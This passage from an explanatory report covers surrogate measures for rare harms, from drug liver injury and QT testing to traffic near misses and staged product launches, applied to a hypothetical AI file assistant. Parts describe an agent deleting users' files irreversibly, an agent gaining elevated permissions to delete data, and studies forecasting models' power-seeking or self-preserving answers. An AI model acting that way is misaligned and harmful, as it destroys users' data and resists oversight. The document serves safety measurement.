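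A few warning cases are enough for regulators to act. The FDA considers one case in a drug's trials worrying and two highly predictive of severe liver injury. Trials of the heart drug dilevalol produced two cases among about 1,000 people, and the FDA did not approve it. A study in Portugal later found fatal liver injury in people taking the drug.

A trial that looks for the warning event instead of the failure needs far fewer people. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of an event that affects one person in n, researchers need about 3n people. That means about 30,000 people for a liver failure that affects one in 10,000, but only about 3,000 for a warning that affects one in 1,000.

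Researchers have validated the one-in-ten figure by following patients who met the criteria. In large studies in Spain and Sweden, about 10 percent of patients with drug-induced liver injury plus either jaundice or high bilirubin died or needed a transplant. *Natural History of Idiosyncratic Drug‐Induced Liver Injury and Prognostic Models* (Devarbhavi and Andrade, 2025) reports rates above 10 percent in registries from several countries. The FDA also compares predictions for individual drugs with what happened later.

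| Drug | Hy's law cases in trials | Liver failure predicted by the one-tenth rule | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromfenac | 2 in 1,195 | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 10,000 after approval |
| Troglitazone | 2 in 2,510 | About 1 in 12,500 | 1 death among 585 people in a later trial, and many reports after approval |
| Ximelagatran | 13 in about 7,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | At least 1 death among the same 7,000 people |

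These predictions are roughly the right size, even though they rest on a handful of cases. The FDA knew of no drug that produced Hy's law cases and then proved safe for the liver in wider use. But companies often abandon a drug after such a warning, as one did with tasosartan after a single case, so nobody learns whether the warning was false.

Hy's law is much less useful for predicting which patients will get worse. In one population study that Devarbhavi and Andrade cite, the criteria identified 68 percent of the people who developed acute liver failure, but only 2 percent of those who met the criteria developed it. The registries' figure may be higher because they collect the most severe cases.

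The chance that a warning leads to failure also seems to vary between drugs. The antibiotic combination amoxicillin-clavulanate is the most common cause of drug-induced liver injury in several Western countries, but it rarely causes liver failure. *Androgenic anabolic steroid-induced liver injury* found no deaths or transplants among 17 steroid users who met Hy's law. This evidence is weaker, because even with a true rate of one in ten, about 17 percent of groups that size would have no deaths or transplants.

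A warning event can also appear too late for a short test to catch it. In short trials of ximelagatran after joint surgery, patients on the drug had no more liver enzyme rises than those on the comparison treatment. In longer trials, 7.6 percent of patients on ximelagatran had enzyme levels above three times the upper limit of normal, compared with 1.1 percent on warfarin, and the rises typically began one to six months after the first dose.

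### The QT interval and sudden death

On an electrocardiogram, the QT interval is the time that the heart's lower chambers take to fire and recharge. Some drugs lengthen it, which can set off torsade de pointes, a rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. Torsade is too rare for a trial to detect an increase in it. According to *False Negative ECG Device Results May Increase the Risk of Adverse Events*, every drug known to cause torsade lengthens the QT interval, corrected for heart rate.

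The FDA's *Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential for Non-Antiarrhythmic Drugs* (2005) describes a dedicated trial that regulators have since expected most new drugs to go through. Researchers usually give healthy volunteers the new drug, often at more than the normal dose, and compare it with a placebo. They also include a drug known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the trial misses that effect, it was not sensitive enough to clear the new drug.

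The new drug passes if the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. The FDA chose this limit to be reasonably sure that the true effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds, because drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause torsade. Failing leads to closer heart monitoring in later trials but does not mean that the drug causes arrhythmia.

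*FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) reports that no drug has left the US market because of torsade since the guideline took effect. Between 2016 and August 2024 the FDA reviewed 424 QT reports, 70 of which involved drugs that lengthened the interval. This record suggests that the warning catches dangerous drugs, but it can't show how many harmless ones companies gave up. Ranolazine, for example, can lengthen the interval but has a low risk of torsade, according to *Adult Human Primary Cardiomyocyte-Based Model*. Ji and colleagues mention concerns that the focus on QT has led companies to abandon promising drugs.

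Even a very large trial cannot settle how much a modest QT effect matters. *Comparative mortality associated with ziprasidone and olanzapine in real-world use* (2011) reports a trial that randomly assigned 18,154 people with schizophrenia to ziprasidone, which lengthens the QT interval, or to olanzapine. Over a year, 0.91 percent of the ziprasidone group and 0.90 percent of the olanzapine group died of causes other than suicide. The relative risk was 1.02 (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.39). At the upper end of that interval, ziprasidone would cause about 35 extra deaths per 10,000 patients a year, so the trial could not rule out a serious rare risk.

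The QT interval is a safer surrogate than the premature heartbeats in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, partly because regulators use it only to flag drugs that may be harmful and don't approve a drug because it shortens the interval. The guideline also excludes drugs that treat arrhythmias, since these may lengthen the interval as part of how they work.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

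Hy's law relies on a conversion factor that researchers obtained by following patients until some died. Road-safety researchers try to avoid waiting for crashes by measuring how close each near miss came to a collision. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A value of zero means contact, so *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) treats ordinary encounters, near misses and collisions as parts of one spectrum.

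The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies a standard version. The analyst keeps only the encounters that came closer than some threshold, fits a curve to how far each one went past it, and extends the curve to contact. The curve is usually a generalised Pareto distribution:

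P(an encounter goes more than x past the threshold) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).

Suppose a junction has 1,000 encounters a year with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.2 seconds. A crash is an encounter in which the time to collision falls to zero, 1.5 seconds below the threshold.

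| Shape of the tail (ξ) | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.55 |
| +0.1 | 3.7 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could be compatible with a crash every thousand years or several a year. With 1,000 near misses, the standard error falls to about 0.03, which still leaves a wide range of possible crash rates.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes an early use of the approach by Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), who studied right-angle crashes at city junctions. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, and estimated the probability of a crash from how much that time varied, without using crash records.

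*Road safety of passing maneuvers* explains that the method's main assumption is that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. This assumption would be a problem for the AI assistant. A company could measure how many days remained before a backup expired when a user restored a deleted file, and treat zero days as a loss. But if backups last 30 days, the closest calls happen around day 29, after a two-week test has ended. The extrapolation would also miss people who open a folder once a year, because their behaviour is not an extreme version of how people who check their files every week behave.

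### The dispute over Heinrich's ratio

Extreme value methods replaced an older practice of multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. The best-known ratio comes from industrial safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion.

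Supporters argue that minor accidents can serve as a surrogate for major ones because both often have the same causes, such as poor training or badly maintained machines, and how badly someone is hurt depends on luck. Critics reply that Heinrich's ratio of minor to major accidents is an average over very different hazards, and that nobody can check it against his original records.

A hypothetical factory illustrates the critics' point about averages. Slips on the stairs cause 300 minor injuries and 0.1 deaths a year, while leaks from a chemical tank cause 3 minor injuries and 0.9 deaths. Overall there are 303 minor injuries per death, close to Heinrich's figure for accidents without injury. If handrails halve the number of slips, minor injuries fall by about 50 percent but deaths by only 5 percent.

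The ratio of warning events to serious failures may be stable enough to use within one hazard, as it roughly is for Hy's law, but a total count across hazards mostly reflects whichever hazard produces the most minor events. For example, if a company counts every assistant action that users undo, most of them might be unwanted formatting changes.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

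AI developers have an advantage over road-safety researchers because they can put a model in the same situation thousands of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures that a small test would miss. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a test that samples one answer will almost certainly record a refusal. The elicitation probability of 0.001 measures how close the model came to failing.

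The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones than any in the test. To forecast them, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They then extend the line to shares too small to appear in the test. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line in the tail. On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the riskiest query by a constant, which is 0.75 in the following invented example.

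| Number of queries | Probability that the riskiest query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 50 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 18 |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the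 new method.

They also forecast whether unusual system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability of such an answer above 0.5, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. A model's choices on such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

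The forecasts depend on only ten data points, and the largest deployments in the study had at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after launch come from the same distribution as those in the test. But users may find new uses for a model, and attackers adapt to it.

The company in the running example could run its assistant on thousands of copies of realistic shared drives, with and without the feature, and forecast how often each version would delete the wrong folder. This would not require data on past users, so a new feature's lack of history would matter less. But the forecast would cover only deletions, not irreversible losses, which also depend on when the owner looks for the folder and whether a backup still exists.

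### Making failures common in order to count them

Several papers from 2026 estimate the probability of a rare failure without extrapolating from milder ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights so that it fails much more often, then correct for the alteration. If p(y) is the original model's probability of producing output y and q(y) is the altered model's, then

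estimated failure probability = average over the altered model's outputs of [p(y)/q(y)] × (1 if y is a failure, 0 if not)

An output that the altered model produces 1,000 times as readily as the original therefore counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller of their two models, 128 samples per estimate were enough, after training, to keep 95 percent of estimates within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability on average. The models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were as simple as whether certain words appeared, because the researchers needed to know the true probabilities.

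The model almost never produces the target failure, so the method needs a more common event to train it towards. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. The agent must issue a delete command to do this, so training can start by making that command more likely.

A poor warning event does less damage here than in an A/B test, because the researchers still count only real failures. If many delete commands are harmless, they waste samples. But if the model can also destroy data by overwriting it, training it to issue delete commands may produce samples with almost no overwriting. The estimate could then be much too low, and nothing in the samples would reveal the error.

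Liu, Didier and colleagues leave the model unchanged in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They pause its partly written answers at intervals and devote more of the sampling to those that look closer to a failure, judging by the model's internal activity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a method for testers without access to a model's internals. It also notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution for sufficiently rare behaviour.

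This work differs from red teaming, in which testers search for any input that makes a model fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A tester who gets the assistant to delete a folder has shown that losses are possible, which the company already knew. The company needs to know whether the feature raises the rate of losses from 10 per million to 20.

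### When a warning event can stand in for a failure

The examples from medicine, roads and AI fit a simple equation. Let W be the rate of warning events, p the chance that a warning event leads to the failure, and D the rate of failures that happen without any warning event. The failure rate is then

L = W × p + D

A company that measures W in a test and takes p from earlier data can predict the effect on L under these conditions:

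- The warning event lies on the path to the failure, and the feature does not open another path. D is then the same in both arms.
- The feature does not change the chance that a warning event leads to the failure, so p is also the same.
- The company records warning events equally well in both arms.

If the feature changes p or D, it has a direct effect in the sense of the surrogacy assumption. Hy's law can fail in each of these ways. Valproic acid can cause brain damage through high ammonia without a notable rise in liver enzymes, so the harm can bypass the warning. Amoxicillin-clavulanate appears to have a low p. The HIV drug atazanavir interferes with how the body processes bilirubin, so a high reading in someone taking it may have a different meaning. The warning can also go unrecorded. In 19 of 94 reported cases of liver failure on troglitazone, patients went from normal tests to irreversible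 injury in less than a month, the recommended interval between tests.

A company could estimate p for its existing product much as researchers did for Hy's law. With 100 million users and 1,000 losses a year, it could trace the losses back to mistaken deletions and estimate p with a standard error of about 3 percent of its value, if it learned of all the losses. The company could not learn from this estimate whether the new feature changes p.

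Knowing the mechanism helps because p depends on several steps. A mistaken deletion becomes irreversible if the owner doesn't notice in time and no backup survives. In a 14-day test, the company can measure how many users notice a deletion within a week and how many have backups. If neither has changed, the company has some evidence that p hasn't changed either. It must still assume that users who don't notice within a week later behave the same way in both arms.

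None of the AI studies described above tests whether an agent's near misses, users' interruptions or reversed actions predict serious incidents. The forecasting methods estimate how often a model produces a given output, not what happens to users afterwards. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved the great majority of requests, and some of those who refused one may have changed their minds. To validate interruptions as a warning, a company would need to know how often the actions users stopped would have caused serious harm, and whether versions with more such interruptions later had more incidents.

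### When the feature removes the warning

Interruptions are a particularly bad warning event for a feature that stops the assistant from asking for confirmation. Suppose the assistant attempts the same number of mistaken deletions with and without the feature. The feature removes the prompt where users would have refused some of these deletions, and users also notice a smaller share of the deletions afterwards. Interruptions therefore fall even though more mistaken deletions go through.

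| Per million users per year | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletions attempted | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Refused at the prompt | 2,000 | 0 |
| Carried out | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Noticed and undone | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Not undone | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Irreversible losses | 10 | 20 |

A company that counts recorded interruptions would see them fall from 2,000 to zero, although irreversible losses double. If it also counts deletions that users undo, the total still falls, from 11,000 to 10,000. Undone deletions alone rise, as losses do, but by only 11 percent. This is the surrogate paradox again, because the feature removes the warning and leaves the danger. Encainide and flecainide likewise suppressed premature heartbeats but more than doubled deaths.

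Even a perfect count of the deletions carried out would show an increase of only 20 percent. The feature also raises p, from one loss per 1,000 mistaken deletions to one per 600, because users undo a smaller share of them. In this example, a deletion that nobody undoes would be a valid warning event, since one in 100 such deletions becomes a loss in both arms.

That number is hard to measure because users do not report mistakes they have not noticed, so the company would have to review deletions itself. If each user deletes ten files a week through the assistant, the million users in each arm make 20 million deletions in 14 days, fewer than 500 of them mistaken. An automated reviewer that wrongly flagged one deletion in 1,000 would raise about 20,000 false alarms in each arm. Those totals would typically differ by around 200 by chance, which is more than the 77 additional mistakes that the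 feature causes, so the company would need a second, more careful review of everything flagged.

The company could measure the change in how often users notice deletions more easily by causing some deletions itself, much as the QT trial includes a drug with a known effect. It could have the assistant delete dummy files that consenting volunteers had agreed to look after, and record how many they restored. With 1,000 such deletions in each arm, a fall in the share restored from 90 to 83 percent would be more than four times its standard error.

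## Launching and following up without a validated surrogate

A company that can't validate its surrogate still has to decide whether to launch. It can calculate how far the old link between surrogate and outcome would have to shift before a gain became a loss, and count warning events during the test. It can also learn from real outcomes, either by using the earliest ones or by controlling who gets the feature and when. These methods work much better for common harms than for rare ones.

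### Correcting the index with the first outcomes

Users often join a test over several weeks, so the company may know the outcomes of the earliest users but have only surrogates for the rest. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, use surrogates to supplement these early outcomes instead of replacing them, so they don't need the surrogacy assumption. Surrogates add the most precision when most outcomes are missing and the surrogates predict them well.

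Prediction-powered inference is one way to combine the two. It starts from the effect observed among early users and adjusts it with the index's predictions:

corrected effect = observed effect among early users + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among early users)

The company estimates λ from how closely the predictions track the outcomes. If λ is zero, the predictions have no influence.

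Suppose the company keeps the assistant test running until it knows the outcomes of a fifth of users. The index predicts a gain of 0.08 useful tasks per week for all users and 0.09 for that fifth, but their observed effect is −0.06. With λ = 1, the corrected effect for all users is −0.06 + (0.08 − 0.09) = −0.07. This matches the true effect in the earlier example, where the index did not capture a direct effect of −0.15.

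*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) develops a version that, in large samples, is at least as precise as using the observed outcomes alone, even if the predictions are poor. The method also suits outcomes that are expensive to measure but not delayed. For example, a language model could grade every task the assistant finishes, and people could grade a random sample to correct for the model's errors.

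The main drawback is that the company has to wait. Hsiao and colleagues point out that the method needs some outcomes from the new study. On day 14 the company has no outcomes for months 2 to 6, so the method can't improve a decision made that day.

### Errors too small to detect but large enough to matter

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (September 2026) compared seven estimators on simulated experiments where the true effect was known. When surrogacy held and a fifth of outcomes had arrived, the surrogate index's typical error was about a third of that of using observed outcomes alone, while the typical error of prediction-powered inference was about 70 percent of it. In a simulated test where outcomes took two weeks to arrive, the correction in prediction-powered inference saved only about half a week of waiting.

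The index did badly when part of the effect bypassed the surrogate. With 10,000 users and a direct effect making up 20 percent of the total, its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect in 68 percent of runs, compared with about 95 percent for the corrected method.

A company that uses the index and switches methods only if the two estimates disagree can keep relying on the index when its intervals are unreliable. In the comparison, this check usually missed a wide range of direct effects that cause the problem.

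| Users in the test | Direct effect at which the index's intervals contain the truth less than 90% of the time | Direct effect at which the check flags a problem more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9% of the total effect | 37% of the total effect |
| 100,000 | 3% of the total effect | 16% of the total effect |

A larger test detects smaller direct effects, but it also narrows the index's intervals, so smaller direct effects are enough to make them wrong.

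The same problem occurred in real data from Hillstrom, an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate was whether a customer visited the website, and the outcome was whether they bought anything. The emails attracted more visitors. Visitors who had received an email were also more likely to buy than those who had not (6.4 percent compared with 5.4 percent), and the index did not capture this second effect.

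In a similar advertising dataset with 14 million users, the check detected the problem every time. In samples of 300,000 of those users, it detected the problem only about a fifth of the time, even though the index's intervals never contained the full-data result.

The corrected method works poorly when outcomes are rare, which is why its intervals were unreliable in samples of 30,000 from the advertising data. At the published rates, the control arm of such a sample would contain fewer than two observed purchases on average. The problem would be worse in the 14-day assistant test, where each arm would have fewer than 0.4 known data losses on average.

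The first outcomes can also mislead because they come from the first people to join. In one simulation, the treatment's direct effect grew during enrolment, and estimates based on the earliest fifth of users were about a third too low, with or without the correction. A company can compare the characteristics of early and late users, but the feature may affect the two groups differently even if those characteristics are similar.

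### Holding some users back after launch

A holdback gives the company a control group after launch. For example, the company could launch the assistant's new feature to 99 million users and keep one million, chosen at random, on the version that asks for confirmation. It could then compare the groups for as long as it maintained both versions.

This works well for common, slow harms. If, after a year, 10,000 people from each group took a skills test without the assistant, the company would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations. It would have to pay for the testing and encourage people in both groups to take part, since the results could mislead if those losing their skills were less willing to be tested. The company doesn't need a surrogate, but it gets the answer only after most users have had the feature for a year.

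For rare harms, the size of the holdback limits what the company can learn. Suppose again that the feature doubles irreversible losses from 10 to 20 per million users a year. The company will know the rate among the 99 million quite precisely, but it expects only 10 losses a year in the holdback. The table shows the chance of detecting the doubling with a test whose false alarm rate is at most 2.5 percent.

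| Users held back | Time since launch | Share of losses discovered | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 months | All | 8% |
| 1 million | 1 year | Half | 27% |
| 1 million | 1 year | All | 70% |
| 10 million | 3 months | All | 98% |

A very large holdback can therefore detect even a rare harm if people discover the losses quickly. But if the feature raised the rate only from 10 to 12 per million, a one-million-user holdback would have about a 7 percent chance of detecting the difference after a year, even though the feature would cause about 200 additional losses in that year. A holdback also misses losses that nobody notices.

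Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where the experts agreed that a few long experiments are often worth running because they let a platform validate its surrogates. A holdback takes engineering work, and it may also be unfair to the people held back, who did not choose to go without the feature. This objection is weak while the company doesn't know whether the feature is safe, because those users may be better off without it. The objection becomes stronger as evidence of a benefit accumulates, so the company should decide in advance how long the holdback will last and what result would end it early.

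Another objection is that the feature will change during the comparison. Teams often revise features, and an algorithm that learns from user data can change even if nobody revises it.

The company could give both groups every model update and vary only whether the assistant asks for confirmation. The comparison would show the effect of removing confirmation across the models used that year, but not whether the current model, used alone, is safe.

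### Releasing the feature in stages

A holdback exposes almost everyone to the feature while the company waits for evidence, whereas a staged release exposes a small group first and uses everyone else as the control. The company should choose the first group at random, because volunteers may be more experienced than other users or keep better backups.

Suppose the company gives the feature to 10 million of its 100 million users. As before, half of all losses take more than 90 days to surface, and the other half surface at a steady rate over those 90 days. The table shows what the company would know at three possible decision dates, assuming none of the slower half has surfaced.

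| Decision date | Known losses expected if the feature is harmless | Known losses expected if it doubles the rate | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Day 90 | 6 | 12 | 58% |
| Day 180, counting only losses from the first 90 days | 12 | 25 | 80% |

Waiting from day 90 to day 180 gives people time to discover losses that have already happened, but the feature doesn't have to stay on during that wait. If it runs for the full 180 days, it will cause about 49 additional losses, compared with about 25 if the assistant goes back to asking for confirmation after 90 days. A full launch would cause about 490 over the same 180 days.

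The drawback is that 90 million people wait six months for a feature that may be useful and harmless. The company will also miss many of the slowest losses, such as the deleted folder of tax records. It can keep following the first group after expanding the release, since that group's late losses will appear months before everyone else's. It must also continue to withhold the feature from some users to have a control group for those losses.

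The company has to choose the waiting period without knowing how long a new kind of failure will stay hidden. Past incidents give some guidance, but they leave out failures that nobody has discovered yet. For deletions, the company can reduce the risk by keeping the first group's deleted files for 400 days instead of 30. If someone restores a file after day 30, the company can count it as a loss that would have been permanent under the 30-day limit. The longer retention requires more storage and doesn't protect data that the assistant damages outside the backup system.

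### Drugs approved before their benefit is confirmed

For more than 30 years, the FDA has used accelerated approval to let drugs launch on a surrogate before the outcome is confirmed. It can approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug's effect on a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* reports 344 accelerated approvals between June 1992 and December 2024. By then, 189 had become full approvals, 45 had been withdrawn, and 110 were still unresolved, most of them less than five years old.

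The FDA sometimes grants full approval to cancer drugs that have not been shown to help patients live longer or feel better. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports on a study of 46 cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63 percent to full approval, but only 43 percent had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life. The other 57 percent includes drugs that failed to show a benefit and some whose trials were unfinished, so it does not measure how many of the drugs are ineffective.

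Confirmation often came late. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a study of 177 required trials, 54 percent of which missed their due date. Trials with less favorable results can also take longer. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, trials that found a large benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. A company that judged its surrogates only by completed follow-up studies might therefore be too optimistic about them.

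The cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) shows what the programme can achieve. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the drug received accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and full approval in 2015, and that it substantially improved ten-year survival compared with earlier treatments. Its manufacturer estimates that accelerated approval got the drug to patients about three years sooner.

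Aducanumab is the best-known failure. The FDA's advisers voted against full approval because the evidence of benefit was weak. In June 2021 the agency instead granted accelerated approval based on the drug's effect on plaque in the brain, and three advisers resigned. The manufacturer, Biogen, withdrew the drug in January 2024 (Healthcare Brew, 2025) and, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, terminated the confirmatory trial. Patients had taken the risk of an early launch, but the trial never established whether the drug worked.

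In late 2022 Congress strengthened the requirement to confirm that drugs given accelerated approval benefit patients. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report progress every 180 days, and the agency can withdraw a drug faster. Before the law, removing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took 30 months because the manufacturer contested the decision. After the law, the FDA took seven months to withdraw the cancer drug Pepaxto, which was also contested.

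Kaltenboeck and colleagues also report that the FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The increase began before the law passed, so the law can't explain all of it. The average time to withdraw a cancer approval fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024. If these periods are approval dates, the comparison exaggerates the improvement, because slow withdrawals of recent approvals haven't happened yet.

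Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed up full approval. Pink Sheet's *US FDA says confirmatory trials should start before accelerated approval* reports that drugs reached full approval nearly two years sooner if the trial was under way when the FDA granted accelerated approval. Better-funded companies may be more likely to start early, which could explain part of the difference. But starting early also makes recruiting easier, because once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer join a trial in which they might not receive it. A software company has the same problem if it looks for a control group after launching a feature to everyone, so it should set up the holdback before launch.

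The precedent is a weaker justification for launching. Accelerated approval is for serious conditions with few other treatments, where patients can die waiting. Users of the file assistant already have a version that works, so waiting would mainly inconvenience them.

### Letting a surrogate stop a launch but not clear it

A surrogate for a drug's benefit may reveal little about its harms. Bevacizumab (Avastin) received accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008 because it appeared to delay the disease's progression. Four later trials did not confirm a benefit. Patients did not live longer, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues link to deaths caused by the treatment.

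One response is to let a bad surrogate result stop a launch, but not to let a good one rule out rare harm. Regulators use the QT interval in roughly this way, and OpenAI now says that behavioural concerns can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

An invented example shows when the rule makes sense. Suppose 5 percent of a company's features seriously increase the risk of a rare harm, and a warning signal appears in tests of 60 percent of the harmful features and 5 percent of the harmless ones. A warning then raises the chance that a feature is harmful from 5 to 39 percent, while a clean test lowers it to 2.2 percent.

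The clean test provides some reassurance, but how much depends on the share of harmful features the signal catches. If it caught only 10 percent, a clean test would leave the risk at 4.7 percent, almost unchanged. Companies rarely know this share for harms that are rare and late. Until they do, it is sensible not to treat a clean test as clearance. A company that showed its signal caught nearly all harmful features would have good reason to relax the rule.

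The more serious objection is that the rule blocks useful features because of noisy signals. A company that stopped every launch with a bad early result would have cancelled YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's notification filter. To limit this, the company could stop a launch only for bad results on measures that are on the causal path to a serious harm. A rise in mistaken deletions would be enough to stop a launch, but a fall in time spent would only be a reason to test for longer.

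Monitoring too many warning signals also causes false alarms. If the company tracks 20 independent signals and each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 64 percent of harmless features will trigger at least one alarm.

Caution can also reduce average gains. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* simulated a company that ran 200 small experiments and launched every feature with a significant gain. In the version where a tenth of the features had long-term effects opposite to their short-term ones, the surrogate index led to about 3.2 harmful launches, compared with 0.35 for prediction-powered inference. But prediction-powered inference gave up 72 percent of the possible gains, compared with 55 percent for the index, because it approved fewer good features. The simulation let small gains offset harms of the same size, which is reasonable for engagement but not for losing someone's only copy of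 their tax records.

To set a threshold, the company has to compare the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the chance that a flagged feature is harmful, L the net loss from launching a harmful feature, and B the benefit of launching a harmless one. If the only choice is to launch or cancel, the company should cancel when

p × L > (1 − p) × B

With p at 39 percent, cancelling is right if the loss from a harmful launch is more than about 1.6 times the gain from a harmless one. If the company instead uses the 20 noisy signals, and together they catch 90 percent of harmful features, p is only about 7 percent, and the loss would have to be more than about 13.5 times the gain to justify cancelling. The company can also run a larger test or a staged release, so that a false alarm delays a harmless feature instead of cancelling it.

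The company could estimate p from its own record if it knew how often warnings had preceded harmful and harmless launches. But if it cancels every flagged feature, it will never learn which warnings were false. It could instead release some features with weak warnings to small random groups of users, follow those users until most losses would have surfaced, and keep extended backups. For harms as rare as the data losses in this example, each release would need millions of users, so the company would have to set its first thresholds largely by judgement.
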